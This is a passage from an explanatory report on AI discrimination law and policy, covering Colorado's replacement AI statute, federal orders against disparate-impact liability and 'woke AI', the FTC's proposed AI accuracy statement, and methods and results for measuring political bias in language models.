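| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, correction of data, human appeal if technically feasible | Account of the AI's role within 30 days, correction of data, human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Diversity exemption | Yes | Removed |

Under the new law, the online lender could still use the model with the impact ratio of 0.70, but it would have to tell applicants that it uses automated technology. A Black applicant it refused would learn what part the model played, could correct a wrong income figure, and could ask for a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision.

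These rights help when the lender has made a mistake about one person. They do little about disparate impact, because every applicant's data can be accurate while the model puts too much weight on a factor that disadvantages Black applicants. A human reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction, so an applicant can't use that right to challenge the score itself.

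The new law also has wide exemptions. Most of it doesn't apply to health-care providers in Colorado, except when they make employment decisions. A hospital that used software like the US health-care algorithm to allocate extra nursing would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

### Who is liable for discrimination now

SB 26-189 leaves discrimination to the state's existing civil rights law, under which people can still sue, and has courts divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to, and the product materially influenced the decision.

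Suppose a refused applicant wins a discrimination case against the online lender. If the lender used the credit model as sold, the court might assign 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the lender. If the lender had instead adapted a tool sold for sorting marketing emails, the developer would owe nothing under this provision. A developer generally can't use its contract to make the lender pay the developer's share.

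The replacement law is stronger than the 2024 law in one respect, because it includes a rule for dividing fault in private lawsuits, which the 2024 law lacked. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants had to persuade a judge that federal law could apply to a software vendor at all. Colorado's statute now settles much of that question. Applicants will also learn that a company uses automated technology, and can ask for the product's name and developer, which rejected applicants in New York often can't find out. But they still need evidence that the tool treats groups differently. The 2024 law would have required companies to look for that evidence before anyone sued, although applicants would have needed a lawsuit to see it.

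### The rules and the stay on enforcement

By 1 January 2027, when the new law takes effect, the attorney general has to adopt rules to implement it. Weiser's office published draft rules on 11 August, revised them on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October.

Much of the argument is about when a tool "materially influences" a decision. In the first draft, regulators asked the public to choose between two tests, and the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Under the October draft, regulators would presume influence if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about a person and the decision matched it. A company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial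 information.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that a careful loan officer who reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption. That is true, but the lender, not the applicant, holds the records of how the officer decided. Under New York's narrower test, outsiders can't check an employer's claim that the audit law doesn't cover its tool.

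The Chamber also opposes a requirement to name every source of personal data, including sources further up the supply chain. It wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties take effect. So far it has only a statement that Weiser will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which doesn't bind him or a successor. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents consumer lenders, made a similar complaint about the timetable.

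Consumer groups think the rules are too weak. At the October hearing, Kara Williams of EPIC warned that many of the provisions would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. In July, EPIC and its allies had asked for rules that would close loopholes in the statute. The rules can clarify notices and human review, but they can't restore the testing duties the legislature repealed.

Enforcement will probably start late in any case. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge approved a pause that Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department had requested. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs before the 15th day after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction. The pause covers SB 24-205 and any replacement passed in the same session. xAI has 28 days after the final rules to make its request. If Weiser adopted the rules on 31 December, xAI would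 have until 28 January, and the court would then need time to rule.

The order isn't limited to xAI, so as written it protects every company the law covers. It doesn't specify what happens if xAI finds the new law tolerable and never asks for an injunction. Someone might then have to ask the court to end the pause. People can still sue under civil rights law during the pause.

The pause may also have mattered for the old law, whose duties were due to start on 30 June 2026. SB 26-189 does not separately postpone those duties and takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so they may technically have applied for six months. Nobody could have enforced them, however, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the old law "never implemented".

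### Why Colorado gave up the fairness duties

One explanation is that fairness duties are politically fragile. The Justice Department attacked parts of the law, and the legislature removed them within weeks. The printed list of sponsors for the 2024 law includes only Democrats, while the list for its replacement also includes several Republicans.

Federal pressure may have helped to end two years of deadlock, but it didn't create the opposition to the law. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, mainly because he worried about innovation, and his plan to drop the bias audits came out before xAI sued. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who sponsored the original law, also sponsored the replacement. SB 24-205 had no rules on severe risks, so its fairness duties didn't cause any such rules to be repealed. The fairness duties were repealed even though they were in a law of their own.

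The other explanation is that the law's design was unworkable. Companies could not easily plan for "reasonable care" because the law named no fairness measure and no acceptable gap between groups. Developers also had to foresee discrimination in products that customers would run on their own data. The governor, the attorney general and the industry all wanted changes, and several task forces worked on the problem.

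But the law never took effect, and much of what it required was not new. Lenders already do similar testing under the fair lending laws, also without an official threshold. SB 24-205 treated banks as compliant if their regulators already required regular discrimination audits and other safeguards at least as strict as its own. The duties were therefore workable for large lenders, though perhaps not for a company with 60 employees and no compliance department. Lawmakers removed the duties rather than specify a measure of discrimination, raise the exemption's size limit above 50 employees or phase the duties in.

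Cost and legal exposure explain the repeal better than either theory does alone. Business groups still call parts of the new regime unworkable and its timetable too short, even though it does not require testing for discrimination. Colorado also still has a separate statute that bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through their algorithms and predictive models, and SB 26-189 treats insurers covered by that statute as compliant in their insurance business.

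## Federal rules on "unbiased" AI and tests of political bias

The Trump administration opposes laws that hold companies responsible for unequal outcomes, as Colorado's first AI law did, but it has its own rules on bias. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be politically neutral. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has also proposed treating some attempts to reduce disparate impact as deception.

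### The retreat from disparate-impact enforcement

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The rationale was that an employer liable for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid such results, which is much the same argument the Justice Department later made against Colorado's law.

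Several agencies followed the order:

- The EEOC told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.
- In 2026 the CFPB removed it from its main fair lending rule.

The president can't repeal a statute, however. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states can still enforce their own laws. But federal investigators could demand an employer's records on other applicants, while an individual usually has to go to court to get them.

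The agencies still enforce the law against disparate treatment. An employer that told a language model to reject women would face the same risk of federal enforcement as before, but that risk would be much lower for an employer whose model had an impact ratio of 0.6 for women.

### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It applies to large language models that agencies buy and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles":

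1. **Truth-seeking.** A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
2. **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers "in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

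The exception in the second principle would let an agency buy some slanted products, such as a model that argues one side of a debate for training purposes, as long as its users could see the instruction to do so.

The order is less neutral about which ideas count as dogma. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three groups that campaign on free expression and technology, quote its list: "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". Some of these are political programmes, but others involve claims that researchers can test. An official who took the list literally might object to a model that accurately described how the US health-care software passed over sick Black patients. The truth-seeking principle would require that description, and the order doesn't specify which principle takes precedence.

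### What vendors have to supply

The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025, in a memo numbered M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- the acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises training, risks and test scores;
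- guides or other resources for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the two principles.

An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can also ask for:

- training steps that affect how factual the model is, the standing instructions it receives, and what its filters block;
- results of the vendor's bias tests and the methods behind them, such as pairs of prompts on political topics;
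- any training that took place abroad, and any changes made to comply with the rules of a government other than the US federal government;
- the controls that customers can adjust, and any changes that a reseller has made to the developer's model.

The wording about other governments covers US states as well as foreign countries. A vendor that changed its model to comply with a state discrimination law or the EU AI Act might therefore have to disclose the change to a federal customer, who could treat it as a sign of ideological bias.

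Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include terms on the principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract for default. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

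These duties are lighter than the phrase "woke AI" suggests. The memo sets no pass mark, requires no particular test or independent auditor, and advises agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. A large developer could meet the minimum with documents it already publishes. The request for bias tests isn't limited to politics, so an agency could also use the rules to ask how a model treats job applicants of different races.

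Without a defined test, though, a vendor can't know in advance what will lose it the contract. China's standard has a similar problem, since officials there decide which answers are unacceptable. The American rule is much narrower because a vendor can sell a different model to everyone else. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories, who object strongly to federal control over what chatbots say, concede that the order "may well be permissible" for the government's own purchases.

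### The FTC's argument

Executive Order 14365, signed on the same day as the memo, was directed at the private market. It told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC published its explanation on 1 July 2026, almost four months late according to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*. By then Colorado had replaced the law that the order singled out.

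The law firms that summarised the proposal, in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* and Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), set out roughly this argument:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. They thereby promise, explicitly or implicitly, the best output that is reasonably achievable.
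2. Users believe them. The FTC cites one developer's finding that consumers accept outputs without further checking more than 90% of the time. Users therefore reasonably expect accuracy.
3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards some other goal, without telling users, is likely to deceive them. Its motive doesn't matter, so obeying a state law is no defence.
4. A company can avoid this by telling users about the other goal. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent, and a line in the terms of service may not be enough.
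5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its users conflicts with federal law, which pre-empts it.

Ordinary mistakes by a model don't count as deception, and not every compromise on accuracy does either. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC accepts that systems also have to be brief, clear and relevant, and that users sometimes want fiction.

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks applicants for sales jobs, and has adjusted it to narrow a gap between men and women. Under the FTC's theory, the vendor deceives employers if it advertises the ranking as the most accurate available without disclosing the adjustment, but not if it explains the adjustment clearly wherever employers use the tool.

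The central idea of the first four steps is sensible. If a company promised objective answers but secretly trained its chatbot to favour one political party, most people would call that deception, whichever party it was. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a free-market research centre, agrees that the FTC may act against false claims in AI companies' advertising.

The fifth step is much weaker, because the fourth undermines it. A vendor that can satisfy the FTC by disclosing an adjustment can obey both state and federal law. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes this impossible. As Arnold & Porter anticipate, the FTC could argue that state liability obstructs the purpose of federal law by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose properly. But ICLE points out that state AI laws don't necessarily frustrate that purpose, and that courts are unlikely to defer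 much to a policy statement.

The FTC also applies the theory to Colorado's new law, because developers could still be liable for discrimination when customers use their products. That liability now comes from ordinary civil rights law. If this liability conflicts with federal deception law, many older rules against disparate impact might too, including some that Congress wrote.

### Objections from several directions

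In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations point out that the FTC cites no case of a company deceiving a consumer by trying to comply with a civil rights law or state AI rule. They also dispute that people trust AI, citing surveys by YouGov and Gallup. The surveys and the FTC's 90% figure may both be right, since people who distrust chatbots in general may still not check the answers they get.

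The committee's better argument is about whose expectations count. An applicant for a flat doesn't choose the landlord's screening software and has no "objective" for it to serve. The committee imagines software that approves white applicants and rejects similar Black ones, and finds it bizarre that correcting it could count as deception. The FTC would presumably answer that the landlord only needs an honest description of the software. But companies unsure whether a correction is legal may not make one, and the committee expects that uncertainty to weaken compliance with civil rights law.

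Free-speech groups object to having a federal agency judge accuracy at all. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers either to change their editorial practices or to carry a government-approved warning about their ideology. They add that a future FTC could use the same power against a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate science. They also argue that the FTC has taken a side, because the statement warns against "so-called 'equity'" and against correcting "historical injustices" but gives no equivalent warning about conservative goals.

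Several free-market groups dislike state AI laws, as the FTC does, but disagree with its remedy. R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) backs a national framework from Congress and opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC. ICLE doubts that AI companies have made the promise on which the FTC's theory depends. OpenAI tells users that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI publish similar warnings. These warnings don't fully address the FTC's concern, because they cover mistakes rather than deliberate steering.

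The FTC would probably say that it wants to regulate commercial claims, which have less constitutional protection than opinions. That defence works for an advertisement, but less well when the only evidence of a false promise is the content of a chatbot's answers. xAI, an ally of the administration, also relied on the idea that building a model is protected expression in its case against Colorado. If a court accepts that idea, it will limit the FTC too.

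The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has no legal effect yet. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on it, according to the FTC. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

### Does reducing bias reduce accuracy?

The FTC assumes that altering a model to reduce disparate impact makes it less accurate. Sometimes it does, but sometimes it makes the model more accurate, even for the same lender.

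Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans. The lender's model rates 70 applicants in group A and 50 in group B as strong, and the rest as weak. In both groups, 90% of strong applicants and 40% of weak ones would repay. The lender approves only the strong applicants. A decision counts as correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't.

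The lender could equalise the approval rates by approving 20 randomly chosen weak applicants from group B. Only 8 of them would repay, so the lender would make 8 correct decisions, compared with 12 if it refused all 20.

Suppose the lender checks rent records instead, and approves anyone who has always paid their rent on time. Twenty of the weak applicants in group B meet this test, and 18 of those 20 would repay their loans. None of the weak applicants in group A meets it.

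| | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Impact ratio | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 50 | 0.71 | 156 of 200 (78%) |
| Approve 20 weak applicants from group B at random | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 152 of 200 (76%) |
| Approve weak applicants with good rent records | 70 | 70 | 1.00 | 172 of 200 (86%) |

Random approvals reduce accuracy because the lender ignores information it has. They also depend on the applicant's group, which makes them disparate treatment. Rent records improve accuracy because the original model lacked relevant information, and the lender can apply the same rule to everyone.

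In real systems, too, reducing bias can make results worse or better. Standard bias corrections tended to worsen predictions from the COMPAS data, but a hospital looking for its sickest patients got a better tool when the developer reduced the bias in its health-care software. By the FTC's own test, the biased version, not the corrected one, departed from what the hospital wanted.

It's often unclear what accuracy would mean for a chatbot. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories point out that a medical classifier has right answers to check against, but that accuracy is a vaguer idea for judging job applications and "incoherent" for the overall behaviour of a language model. A model fresh from its initial training only predicts text, and developers have to make many choices to turn it into a useful assistant, so there is no unaltered, truthful version for a state law to distort. This argument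 is weaker for individual answers, because a chatbot can be plainly wrong about who signed the Declaration of Independence, and a developer who made it wrong on purpose would have made it less accurate.

### How to measure political bias

Agencies need a way to measure neutrality if they are going to buy "neutral" models. In the most common method, a tester writes two requests that differ only in their political side, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them, and compares the answers. Like the paired résumé test, this method looks for different treatment, but of opinions instead of people. An administration that accepts the law on disparate treatment and rejects disparate impact can therefore support such tests without contradicting itself.

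The comparison is harder than with résumés, because the two answers are essays and not a "yes" or "no". Developers have another language model grade them. *Clash of Languages* (2026), an independent study from November that uses Anthropic's grading rules, has the grader make three judgements:

- **Even-handedness.** The grader sees both answers and picks one of three verdicts on the pair.
- **Refusal.** It rates each answer on a five-level scale for how fully the model did what the user asked.
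- **Hedging.** It rates how much each answer qualifies its position with counterarguments, caveats or expressions of doubt.

For refusals and hedging, the researchers subtract the "pro" side's score from the "con" side's score. Suppose 1 means the model fully complied and 5 means it refused. If essays against a policy average 2.1 and essays in favour average 1.6, the gap is 0.5, and the model is less willing to write the essays against the policy.

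A gap near zero doesn't prove neutrality, because opposite gaps can cancel. A model might refuse to argue against abortion rights and refuse to argue for a border wall. The first refusal counts as "con" and the second as "pro", yet both disadvantage conservatives, so the tester also has to record which side of each topic is left and which is right.

Refusals can inflate the even-handedness score too. If the grader counts equal refusals as even-handed, a model that refused every request would score 100% despite being useless. A model that treats both sides equally well in 60 of 100 pairs, favours one side in 10 and refuses both requests in 30 would score 90%, compared with 86% on the 70 pairs it answered.

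### OpenAI's and Anthropic's results

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a different method. The company wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic from different political perspectives. Some are loaded, such as one that asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. A grading model scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (heavily biased) on five faults:

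- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- echoing or amplifying the user's stance;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other;
- refusing political questions without good reason.

OpenAI found about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* adds the company's estimate that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any political bias. That figure probably depends on how often people ask about politics. If politics came up in 1% of answers, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. The Decoder reports that strongly liberal prompts produced more bias than strongly conservative ones, though the difference was smaller in GPT-5. One of the five faults is agreeing too eagerly with the user, so the models may have either flattered liberals more or argued with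 them more.

A month or so later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported paired tests of six models, using thousands of prompts on hundreds of political stances. Fortune (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* give the share of pairs that the grader judged even-handed:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
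| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. Anthropic's test put two competitors ahead of its own models, which is some reassurance. But a Claude model did the grading, and the choice of grader mattered. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An agency that wrote "at least 90% even-handed" into a contract would have to name the grader as well as the test.

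### Newer tests

*Clash of Languages* found that the political neutrality of language models also depends on the language of the prompt, so a model that passes a test in English could still be slanted in Spanish. One line in Vought's memo advises agencies that some tests will need to compare several languages.

Other researchers give models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) examines how far a model's position depends on the test conditions, including the wording of the instructions and whether the model plays a character. It predicted that capable models would land on the libertarian left and that the smallest ones would land near the centre because they barely understand the questions. Such models give answers with no consistent direction, which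 average out to a position that looks moderate. Random scores made one of New York's hiring tools look fair in the same way.

A questionnaire also measures something different from a paired test, because a model could choose left-wing answers when forced to pick one and still write equally good essays for both sides. The paired test is more useful to a government office that uses a model to summarise public comments, and a test on real comments would be more useful still. *Navigating the digital spectrum* comes slightly closer to that by checking whether a political role changes how models perform on sensitive classification tasks.

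### What "neutral" means

Even-handedness is a reasonable goal when people disagree about values, as they do about abortion or the right level of tax, but not when one side has the facts wrong. If one user asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and another for evidence that they don't, two equally persuasive answers would pass a paired test but mislead the first user. Here the order's two principles conflict, much as measures of fairness do. Testers can avoid the problem by leaving out questions with settled answers, but deciding which questions are settled is often political.

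Critics also object to how developers define neutrality. Anthropic's instructions for neutral answers include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", which The Decoder takes as evidence that the company is adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States. That could be right, since companies want federal contracts, but the instructions could also be meant to correct a real slant. The phrase alone isn't enough to tell which. A better check would be whether the instructions also make the model describe progressive positions in terms that progressives accept.

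Asking the public doesn't settle what counts as neutral. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories quote a 2026 paper by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock, who warn that even a representative panel of human raters will pass on the norms and biases of its own society and time. A model that seems neutral to Americans in 2026 might seem slanted to Germans, or to Americans from 2006.

Hiring auditors also have to judge what is unfair, but they have more evidence and precedent to use. An employer can check whether the people it hired did the job well, and courts have spent decades deciding what counts as discrimination in hiring. Someone judging whether a paragraph about immigration is biased has no comparable outcomes or rulings to consult.

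### Audit proposals in Congress

No federal law requires private companies to have their AI audited for political or demographic bias, but members of Congress have proposed requiring both kinds of audit. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, published a discussion draft in March 2026 that would require outside audits of some AI systems for discrimination by political affiliation. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Democrats reintroduced in December 2025, would require independent audits of algorithms used in decisions such as hiring and lending, and would cover disparate impact.

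Both proposals would make companies pay outsiders to look for unequal treatment and report what they find. An auditor could test the same model with both paired prompts and paired résumés. The proposals differ on whom the audit should protect and whether unequal outcomes are enough to show that something is wrong.
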